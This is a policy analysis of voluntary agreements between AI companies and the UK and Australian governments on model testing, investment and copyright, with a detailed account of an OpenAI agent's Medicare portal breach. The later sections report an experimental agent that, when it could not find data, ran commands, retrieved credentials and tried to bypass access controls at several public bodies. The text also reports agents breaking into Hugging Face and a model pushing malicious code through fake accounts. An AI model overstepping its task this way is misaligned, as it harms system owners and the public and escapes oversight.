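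OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but it gave no date. According to The Next Web, the regulatory problem was Britain's rules on AI and copyright.

OpenAI may have had reasons for the pause beyond those it stated. Bloomberg noted that the company was reining in its spending plans ahead of a stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties might also have played a part. Industrial electricity was already expensive in Britain when OpenAI announced the project, so energy prices alone don't explain why the company paused it seven months later. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned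 to expand its London office, which costs far less than building a data centre.

OpenAI's statement says "we continue to explore Stargate UK", and the company had agreed in the memorandum to explore. It could therefore stop work on the largest project associated with the partnership without breaching the text, and the government had no clause under which to object.

### An institute older than the memoranda

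Britain's testing arrangements are stronger than its infrastructure plans, and the memoranda account for only a small part of the difference. The AI Security Institute began work in November 2023, fifteen months before DSIT signed with Anthropic. By the time ministers were negotiating the memoranda, its staff had tested the main companies' models and built working relationships with those companies.

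Money is one of the institute's advantages. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Bloomberg has described the institute, a directorate of DSIT, as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. DSIT (2024) awarded the consultancy Capgemini £4.5 million to help supply the institute with AI specialists for less than a year. In July 2025 the department published another award, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), for an outside partner to help study models' ability to hack and to work on their own.

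Staff are harder for the institute to get than money, because the companies it tests recruit the same people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They also report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Britain thus influences how others test models without needing any company's permission.

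Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on DSIT's annual report, say that its testing before release found dozens of vulnerabilities. The clearest cases of findings changing a product are still those from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic repaired or rebuilt safeguards that British testers had broken. No company appears to have publicly delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed the problems in time, no finding was serious enough, or a company went ahead anyway.

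The institute also publishes research for a wider audience, including a Frontier AI Trends Report and a large experimental study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). That month it also reported serious misconduct by a model during one of its own tests (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*).

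The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers can examine an open model in any depth without anyone's consent. If the gap stays this small, an institute denied access to a closed model could study roughly comparable cyber abilities in an open one within about half a year. That is too late to protect anyone from the new closed model, but much better than knowing nothing about its abilities.

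### Forty days without early access

Britain's access proved insecure in September 2026. Anthropic released its new model in two forms: Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users only. The summary of the model's safety report, *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, cites outside testing by METR, but the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

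This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. But they had no access to the model before release, or to the version with fewer safeguards, which matters most for judging how dangerous the model would be in a capable attacker's hands.

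The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the American government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

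The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This partly makes sense, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched theirs. The senior official also gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The request fitted a trend that Constantin (2026) had described in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, with the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

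On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test them before the Americans had. Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear whether it complied.

The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to the Telegraph's report of 11 October, which The Straits Times carried. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the date on the Mythos 5.1 system card gives 40 days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that the institute was now evaluating the latest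 generation of models, after work with developers and the American government. For any model launched in September, those tests came after the release.

Anthropic probably did not break its memorandum. It had agreed to continue a research collaboration, and withholding one model, or even two, does not end it. A clause with a deadline, such as 14 days before every release, would have made the lapse obvious and given the British government a specific complaint. But Anthropic would still have had to choose between a voluntary promise to Britain and a request from the US government, which had taken its models off the market in June. The Google DeepMind clause has not been publicly tested in this way, because reports of the White House's request mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

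Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, and they want it to do more work that doesn't require such access, such as setting standards for British testing firms and researching ways to verify companies' claims about their systems. This seems a sensible precaution in case companies withhold access, but the institute's advice would lose much of its value if it saw new models only when the public did.

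Parliament could give the institute the power it lacks. Narayan promised on 12 October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. But the main measures he announced concern the government's own cyber defences, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and preparation for emergencies involving AI agents. They would not require a company to show the institute a model before releasing it.

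## Australia: the texts signed with Anthropic and Microsoft

Australia signed its first memorandum with a frontier AI company, Anthropic, on 1 April 2026, more than a year after Britain. It signed another with Microsoft on 23 April and published both texts in full. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the AI Safety Institute, signed both memoranda. It says that in the National AI Plan of December 2025, ministers promised "collaborative arrangements" with leading AI and technology companies.

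Neither text contains a clause on access to models. Such a clause could have made a bigger difference in Australia, whose institute was still starting up, than in Britain, which already had an experienced testing body when it signed with Anthropic.

Outsiders can also follow part of the Australian negotiations, because three departments have released emails and briefing papers under freedom-of-information law. Officials blacked out many pages, including much of the material that would show what Anthropic wanted.

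### The Anthropic memorandum, clause by clause

The first of the memorandum's five parts mostly describes shared hopes. Anthropic is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values", which adds little, since it has to obey Australian law anyway. In clause 1.4, which ends the part, the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways". Several later clauses have no main verb of their own and depend on this "intend", so they state only intentions.

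Clause 2.1, the main clause on safety, is one of these. The parties intend to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with public bodies that work on AI safety and security, including the Australian institute, so that both sides better understand AI's capabilities and risks. The clause doesn't mention evaluations or access to models, before or after release. A technical exchange can be just a briefing, and one video call a year would arguably satisfy the clause.

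In clause 2.2, Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with its universities, including on safety research. The company had announced three weeks earlier that it would open a Sydney office, so some of the expansion was already happening.

Under clause 3.1, the parties intend to use Anthropic's usage data, the Economic Index, to study AI's effects on productivity and society, particularly in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The clause does not oblige Anthropic to share more than it already publishes. Before the signing, the Australian Treasury (2026) had used the index in a brief for the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers. The brief ranked Australia seventh of 116 countries for use of Claude and listed drafting emails, academic assignments and troubleshooting IT problems as the most common tasks.

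On energy, Anthropic "recognises the importance" of expanding supply and transmission and "welcomes opportunities to engage" with the government on planning. This is weaker than the company's earlier promise. According to an Australian Financial Review article in the Treasury's file, Evan Frondorf, Anthropic's head of external partnerships and policy, had told a Senate committee that the company would pay for new power generation and grid upgrades if it built data centres in Australia.

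Clause 3.3 is the firmest commitment because it names the party that will act, uses "will", and refers to a published standard. In it, Anthropic supports the government's Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers, a policy document from 23 March 2026, and "will align its Australian operations with those expectations". The Expectations ask developers to deal with local communities in good faith, avoid harming energy and water infrastructure, create opportunities for Australian workers and help build local technical skills. If Anthropic built a data centre that strained a town's water supply, residents could cite this clause as the commitment it had broken.

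This clause is firmer than any on safety, but it will have little effect until Anthropic has data centres it can apply to. In March 2026 the company was building its own data centres only in the United States. It was also considering renting capacity in Australia from other firms, and the clause doesn't make clear whether "its Australian operations" would include a building that someone else owns.

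Under clause 4.1, the parties forecast infrastructure needs and look for "sustainable solutions" that could make Australia a regional hub. Part 5 covers the domestic economy. The parties intend to support start-ups, research and training, which "could include" work with two public bodies, the National AI Centre and the Future Skills Organisation. Anthropic "intends to take steps towards" letting Australian companies and researchers benefit from its infrastructure, but this wording does not commit it to giving anyone access. It also "will promote and support skills development for workers", which is worded more firmly, though almost any training event would meet the commitment.

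Clause 5.3, on public services, provides for exploring opportunities to help the Australian Public Service carry out its own AI plan, including training staff, finding practical uses for AI and "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The last item is the only part of the text that addresses how Anthropic's models should behave, and the clause provides only for exploring it.

Under the closing statement, the memorandum has no legal effect, provides no special treatment and does not commit either party to future arrangements. The memorandum sets no end date or review date, and has no rule on whether the institute may publish what it learns.

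### What the announcements add

The government's title for the memorandum refers to "collaboration on AI opportunities", while Anthropic (2026) announced it as a memorandum "for AI safety and research". The table compares the signed text with the department's summary and Anthropic's announcement.

| Matter | Signed text | Department's summary | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | The parties "intend" to have "technical exchanges and collaborations" | Anthropic will "work with" the institute on safety, technical exchanges and emerging risks | Anthropic "will share our findings" on capabilities and risks |
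| Evaluations | Nothing | Nothing | Anthropic will "participate in joint safety and security evaluations" |
| Academic research | Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" | Anthropic will "collaborate with local institutions" | Anthropic will "collaborate on research" with Australian institutions |
| Economic Index | The parties intend to draw on it | Anthropic will "help study AI's economic impacts" | Anthropic "will share" the data with the government |
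| Data centres | Anthropic "will align" with the Expectations | Anthropic will "align" with them | Anthropic is "exploring investments", in line with them |
| Public service | "Explore opportunities" | "Explore opportunities" | Nothing |
| Money | Nothing | Nothing | A$3 million in credits for using Claude |

The department's summary differs only slightly from the text. It introduces a whole list with a single "will", which turns things the parties only intended into things Anthropic will do, but it keeps "explore" for the public service. It doesn't mention evaluations.

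Anthropic's announcement goes much further. It includes joint evaluation, which means testing a model and is a bigger commitment than exchanging views. Anthropic also compares the arrangement to those it has with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" have helped governments form an independent view of the technology. Anthropic mentions early access only for those three countries, and the signed text offers Australia nothing similar, although a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that Australia will get early access too.

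The announcement still matters somewhat, because Anthropic made a public promise in its own name that an Australian minister could quote back to the company. But Anthropic wrote the promise alone and did not specify which models it covers, when the tests will happen or who will design them. It can also revise its plans without asking anyone.

It is unusual for the company to claim more for a safety memorandum than the government does. The two sides may have discussed joint evaluations and left them for a later agreement, which would fit how officials described the memorandum internally. The public files don't show whether this happened.

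In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (2026), industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister for technology Andrew Charlton described the safety provision accurately, writing that the text "states Anthropic's intent" to work with the institute. Ayres overstated the energy clause, which secures no investment, when he spoke of "securing investment into Australia's energy grid".

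News coverage then conflated the announcement with the agreement. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* listed "joint safety evaluations" as something the partnership establishes. A reader relying on that report would believe Australia had an agreement to test Anthropic's models.

The A$3 million also appears only in the announcement. It consists of credits that let four institutions use Claude's programming interface without paying. At the Australian National University, medical researchers are using Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases, and the computing school is building it into new courses. The Garvan Institute of Medical Research plans to automate part of the genetic analysis that slows the diagnosis of sick children. Murdoch Children's Research Institute will look for treatments for childhood heart disease, and Curtin University's data science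 institute will use the credits across several fields.

This research could be valuable. But providing the credits probably costs Anthropic less than giving A$3 million in cash would. The institutions can spend the credits only on Anthropic's product, and students who learn to program with Claude may go on using it. The memorandum doesn't oblige Anthropic to renew the credits.

### Microsoft's more specific text

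Most clauses in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) state who will do what. Microsoft "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" with safety institutions, including Australia's. These exchanges include "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities". This makes evaluation a subject for discussion, so Australia's institute could learn how Microsoft tests for dangerous capabilities without testing any of Microsoft's models itself.

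Microsoft also "intends to collaborate" with the institute on research into the risks of how people interact with AI, including overreliance, emotional dependency and how users behave with companion chatbots. The aim is to inform safeguards, particularly for young people and others who may be more vulnerable to harm. The topic suits a small institute because its researchers can study much of it using products already on the market. It is also specific enough that a journalist could ask in a year what the two sides have found.

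On data centres, Microsoft "supports and commits to meeting" the Expectations, which is firmer than Anthropic's promise to align with them. The commitment also applies immediately, since Microsoft's Australian network already had 29 sites, according to IT Brief Australia. But the same clause describes Microsoft's existing global approach as "consistent with the expectations", so the company evidently didn't expect to change much.

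Much of the other detail describes work Microsoft was already doing. It "will continue" working with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on a programme called Cyber Shield. It intends to "continue working" with the public service under an existing purchasing arrangement with the Digital Transformation Agency. Microsoft had many existing activities to list because it has operated in Australia for more than 40 years, whereas Anthropic hadn't yet opened its Sydney office.

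Microsoft's investment pledge is again separate from the memorandum. The company announced the same day that it would invest A$25 billion by the end of 2029 and give three million Australians AI skills by 2028, but the memorandum contains neither figure. It mentions only an intention to keep investing beyond the A$5 billion Microsoft announced in 2023. A brief from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) listed the memorandum and the partnership with the institute among several commitments Microsoft would announce around its chief executive's meeting with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

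The two texts also differ in who signed for the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed for Anthropic PBC, the American company that builds the models. The president of Microsoft Australia and New Zealand signed for Microsoft, and the text adds that "Microsoft may work with Microsoft Corporation" where appropriate. This suggests that Microsoft Corporation, the American parent, is not a party, though the institute would need its cooperation for anything involving unreleased models.

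### What officials advised ministers to seek

Charlton met Amodei on 18 February 2026 at an AI summit in India. *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for the meeting, lists what Australia wanted. The first item was major investments that would benefit the country and add to the energy supply. Officials also suggested asking whether Anthropic would repeat its American promises on grid costs and new power generation, and finding out how copyright law affected its business. The last item was a commitment to work with Australia on "frontier AI safety and security". Officials blacked out the rest of that line and everything under "What they want".

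The brief for the signing on 1 April has three aims: to encourage Anthropic to invest, to recognise the memorandum, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Safety was no longer listed separately, perhaps because officials thought the memorandum had dealt with it, but it still appeared in a message for ministers to deliver about turning "intent into action in key areas like investment, safety and research". The readable parts of both briefs contain no request for access to models or for joint evaluations, though the redacted parts might.

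Two departments released copies of the April brief with different passages blacked out. *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the copy from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that Anthropic had put Australia "high on its list of places to build data centres" outside the United States. The industry department blacked out that sentence in its copies. Both departments withheld the "Sensitivities" section, citing an exemption for material that could damage international relations.

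According to the brief, the memorandum would help Australia by "highlighting Australia as an attractive place to invest" for leading AI companies. So Australia hoped that Anthropic's signature would impress other investors, while Anthropic would gain standing from a prime minister's welcome.

Officials saw the text as a framework for possible later agreements. The April brief compares it to a "head agreement" under which departments might negotiate detailed arrangements, for instance on AI safety, and the Treasury called it an "umbrella". This is a reasonable way to proceed, and it explains why the clauses contain so little detail. But the value of such a document depends mainly on whether the detailed agreements follow, and none on testing appears to have followed so far.

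### How the text changed

The talks were under way by November 2025. On 1 December an adviser to Ayres sent Anthropic a copy of the National AI Plan, a day before its release.

On 3 February 2026 the industry department gave other departments two days to raise any serious objections to the final drafts. Jessica Foote, the official in charge, wrote in an email that there had been "only minor changes" since the previous version, some of them to match a letter of authority from the prime minister. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) later released the email.

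Three days later Candice El-Asmar, then in Charlton's office, sent Anthropic the updated text and wrote that "we have accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions", according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Officials withheld the February draft in full, so it is unclear what the changes were. They could have ranged from corrections to the company's name to the removal of a clause on testing.

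El-Asmar also told Anthropic that the government was "testing 5.3 as additional text", so the idea of including 5.3, the clause on the public service, came from the government side. By 11 February the draft had "in-principle support across the system".

The two sides then discussed when to announce it. They worried the signing might get "lost in the noise" of the Indian summit, and El-Asmar suggested late March, to coincide with Amodei's visit. She also offered quotes from ministers to support Anthropic's announcement of its Sydney office. Anthropic wanted to hold an event for 75 to 100 people at Parliament House and asked whether Charlton would sponsor it.

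The government seems to have asked for the clause on data centres late in the negotiations. On 11 March Simon Writer, a senior official at the industry department, asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise "the Government's proposed Expectations". That evening Foote asked colleagues to draft an edit. Officials blacked out the proposed wording in the emails released with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), so readers can't tell whether Anthropic softened it. At a meeting on 12 March the department agreed to send the company the draft Expectations, which it published eleven days later. The department had also consulted Anthropic while writing them, so the company was promising to follow a policy it had already had a chance to comment on.

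This episode suggests that Australia could get a firm sentence when it asked for one. The government already had a policy that it wanted in the text, and Anthropic agreed within about three weeks. Australia also had some leverage. According to the Treasury's brief, officials planned to build the Expectations into the screening of foreign investments, so a company that ignored them might have had trouble getting a data centre approved. The government had no comparable leverage over access to models.

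The files contain signs of more ambitious talks on safety. An agenda for a one-hour technical meeting between the government and Anthropic gives 15 minutes to testing and monitoring models and another 15 to reporting and work with governments, including "reporting protocols for potential crisis impacting public safety". The topic of another 15-minute item is blacked out. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026) begins with a paper called "Engagement Architecture", but only the title is readable. On 13 March Writer also sent Anthropic a draft confidentiality deed, whose contents officials withheld. These papers may describe access that the memorandum doesn't.

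The Microsoft text is harder to trace because officials withheld most of the advice to the minister. The industry department cleared its submission to the minister on 21 April, two days before the signing, after consulting ten other departments and two agencies (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

### Investment and copyright

Anthropic wanted Australia to adopt a copyright exception for text and data mining, which the memorandum does not mention. AI companies train models on enormous amounts of text, and in Australia they generally need the copyright holder's permission to do so. The exception would have let them copy protected works for training without asking, but the government ruled it out in October 2025.

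Copyright came up alongside the memorandum throughout the negotiations. In November 2025, in an email thread titled "Discussion on collaborative arrangement", a deputy secretary at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told Anthropic whom to contact about the copyright review. In March 2026 Anthropic asked for a call about "issues related to model training", and Ayres's adviser suggested using part of the next meeting on the memorandum to discuss them. The department's notes of that meeting are mostly redacted. Later that month Writer and Anthropic were arranging meetings on copyright in the same emails in which they exchanged final drafts of the memorandum.

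Amodei was also due to meet Chalmers, the Treasurer, on 1 April. Anthropic's emailed request for the meeting mentioned safety, national security, the spread of AI and computing capacity. But according to the Treasury's briefing notes, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*, Amodei wanted to discuss barriers to training AI in Australia, "particularly copyright reform". The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reported that the notes also described a proposed Anthropic investment of US$15 billion (about A$21.6 billion), "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

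Anthropic did not ask for a full exemption. It wanted to know what it would owe and how it should handle the "long tail" of small rights holders who are hard to identify and license one by one. Any developer would face that difficulty, but Anthropic had US$15 billion to offer and was asking for the law to be clarified in a way that would help it.

In its brief, the Treasury disputed Anthropic's claim that American law on the question is settled, and counted 81 lawsuits over AI and copyright in the United States as of February 2026. It advised Chalmers to encourage Anthropic to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders, and noted that Anthropic had made no submission on copyright to the Attorney-General's Department, which was running the review.

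The readable files contain no sign that ministers offered a change in copyright law in return for the memorandum or for investment. David Pocock, an independent senator, later alleged that ministers were considering a copyright carve-out in exchange for at least A$50 billion in data centres and about A$350 million a year for creative workers, which he called "the ultimate dirty deal". The government rejected this description as inaccurate. By September 2026, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026), official documents showed that the government was considering letting AI companies train on Australian works if they made financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders.

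The dispute shows what bargaining power Australia had over testing. Anthropic wanted a change that only Australia's parliament could make, and Australia could have asked for early access to models in return. Officials connected the two subjects at a parliamentary hearing on 18 September, where Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained their models in the country. The memorandum, which the government had signed more than five months earlier, contains nothing of this kind.

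### The institute since the signing

The Australian AI Safety Institute doesn't appear to have announced any tests or research with either company. In June 2026, one of its web pages listed collaboration "under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs" among its activities, but gave no example. The institute may have received briefings or tested models in private.

The page does describe joint testing with other countries, through an international network of government institutes. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on AI agents led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, to which Australia contributed researchers from its national science agency and several private firms. The exercise covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The results came out in July 2025, nine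 months before the first memorandum. The British and Australian institutes have also agreed to share research findings and advice on running evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute*. That might teach Australian testers more than a company briefing would, though Britain may not be free to pass on what it learns about unreleased models.

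The institute's funding is a more basic problem. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that a Senate committee heard the institute would run on a fraction of the funding that similar bodies get overseas. Ayres replied that its features would be comparable to those of its peers. By September it had recruited Australians who had been working in Silicon Valley. But an expert in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* reasonably urged the government to spend real money instead of relying on a non-binding memorandum.

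Another part of the government, ASD, does have access to frontier models. Its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told the September hearing, five months after the signing, that the agency could use "the most advanced frontier models available", apparently including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber defence. This access doesn't give Australia a say in whether a model is safe to release. Bradshaw said that ASD was learning about AI agents that behaved abnormally or escaped "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". She suggested that the law could force companies to give the government early access to new models, so that it could test them and propose safety improvements.

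She also worried that Australia could reach the models only through digital links to the United States, and wanted companies to host some of them locally. The arrangement had proved fragile in June, when a US export order cut off Australians, along with everyone else, from Anthropic's newest models. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that the freeze lasted three weeks. Local hosting would help if a cable failed, but it would do less against another such order, because the company running the model would still be American.

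Soon afterwards, a source told Reuters that Anthropic would not appear at a Senate committee's public hearing on AI on 1 October, and OpenAI wasn't going to attend either, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). The news came days after Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a national health database.

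## Australia: the OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it by mid-August and told Services Australia, the federal agency that runs the site, four weeks later. No law or agreement appears to have required the company to report the incident, so the case gives a fair idea of what a state can expect when sharing information is voluntary.

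### What OpenAI had signed in Australia

OpenAI does not appear to have had a memorandum with the federal government. Godde's August 2026 report on OpenAI's agreement with South Australia, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*, mentions no federal memorandum except Anthropic's.

Malinauskas and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the state's memorandum at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. The memorandum was apparently the first between a major AI company and an Australian state or territory. According to the premier, it will provide opportunities to develop AI skills, speed up local research, attract investment and spread the benefits of AI across the state. He added that any project would be "human-led" and subject to the usual legal, privacy, security and procurement safeguards. None of the aims he announced concerns testing models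 or reporting incidents.

By then, about seven weeks had passed since the agent entered the Medicare portal. OpenAI says it discovered the entry only in mid-August, so Brockman presumably did not know about it when he signed. South Australia would have had little claim to be told anyway, because the systems involved belonged to federal agencies and two other states. OpenAI had also signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, a data-centre company, but that agreement is between two businesses and covers computing capacity.

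### Who knew, and when

On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from those documents and is the main source for the dates below, which are in Australian time. Some other accounts date the entry to 18 June.

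| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public security inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
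| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. It found out when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Better monitoring might have helped during those 54 days, but a duty to report would not have, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

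The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI had recorded the incident and could have sent the same email in August. It could also have raised the matter in person. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to discuss advanced AI models with technology leaders, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident by then.

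The government then took nine days to tell everyone who needed to know. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a routine inbox check almost 36 hours later. The agency's cybersecurity team began testing the reported vulnerability on the Monday and confirmed it on the Tuesday. That day the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the two national offices that coordinate cybersecurity didn't hear about it until around the following Saturday.

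OpenAI also contributed to this delay. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, so a busy security team had some reason to treat the message as routine. But by the Tuesday the agency knew the flaw was real, and it is hard to see why the government's AI safety specialists had to wait another four days.

On 18 September, ASD's head, Abigail Bradshaw, complained to parliament about how her agency learned of misbehaving agents. ASD's cyber centre had received the Services Australia report three days earlier. It is not known whether Bradshaw had seen it.

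Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it first, in New York on 23 September during the United Nations General Assembly.

### OpenAI's account of the harm

OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. The agent ran on an experimental model that the company never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. When the figures proved hard to find, the model took steps that the company had not authorised.

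At Services Australia, the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The company also described activity at three other public bodies:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained technical settings, logs and information about the website, but no individual's crime records.
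- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved report settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. The material they did download appears to have been public already.

The government assessed the harm similarly. Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had obtained personal details and called the direct implications minor, though he considered the incident serious.

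However, OpenAI's account of whether the model had accessed credentials changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more as its review went on. Still, Services Australia spent those first days without information it might have needed to act on, for example by replacing the credentials.

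The incident also shows a limit of agreements on testing before release. The danger came from OpenAI's in-house work with a model it had no plans to release, so a clause that gives an institute access to each model before the public gets it would not have applied.

### The October hearing

The Senate hearing that OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to attend never took place. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that they declined because of short notice. Both companies appeared in Sydney on 6 October before a different committee, parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

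Kwon started with an apology. When asked why OpenAI had reported the breach by email, he said its staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said that in retrospect the company should have gone directly to government officials. His answer explains why OpenAI sent the email where it did, but it explains the four-week delay less well.

According to Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon said OpenAI would notify the parties affected by a breach immediately and keep them updated, even if its information was incomplete. Kwon also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other incidents and would monitor models more closely during training. White also reports an "immediate intervention" system for when OpenAI finds its agents capable of unauthorised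 actions. The promise to notify immediately is the easiest to check, but outsiders can check it only after an incident is known.

Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. This is a small concession, since the company had just promised to report them and a law would require its competitors to do the same.

Outside the hearing, OpenAI also promised dedicated support for the affected agencies, an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents, and money for cyber defences from its US$1 billion global fund, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The report does not specify Australia's share of the fund. The company quickly recovered some standing. On the day Australians read the apology, Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had been constructive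 and open since the breach became public, according to a paraphrase in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had found no evidence that its own models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. If it had, he said, it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That is more precise than anything in the memorandum Anthropic signed. But Orr was describing what Anthropic would have done in OpenAI's place, and the company has given the Australian government no written commitment to do it.

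Anthropic spent much of its time on copyright, which it had also raised while negotiating its memorandum. Jeffrey Bleich, the company's special envoy, said it would be "technically impossible" to get agreements covering everything used to train a model. He said that in its discussions on copyright, Anthropic had explained how training works and what that meant for its ability to operate in Australia.

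### Would Anthropic's text have required earlier notice?

Even if OpenAI had signed the same memorandum as Anthropic on 1 April, eleven weeks before its agent entered the portal, the memorandum would not have required it to tell the government sooner than it did, or at all.

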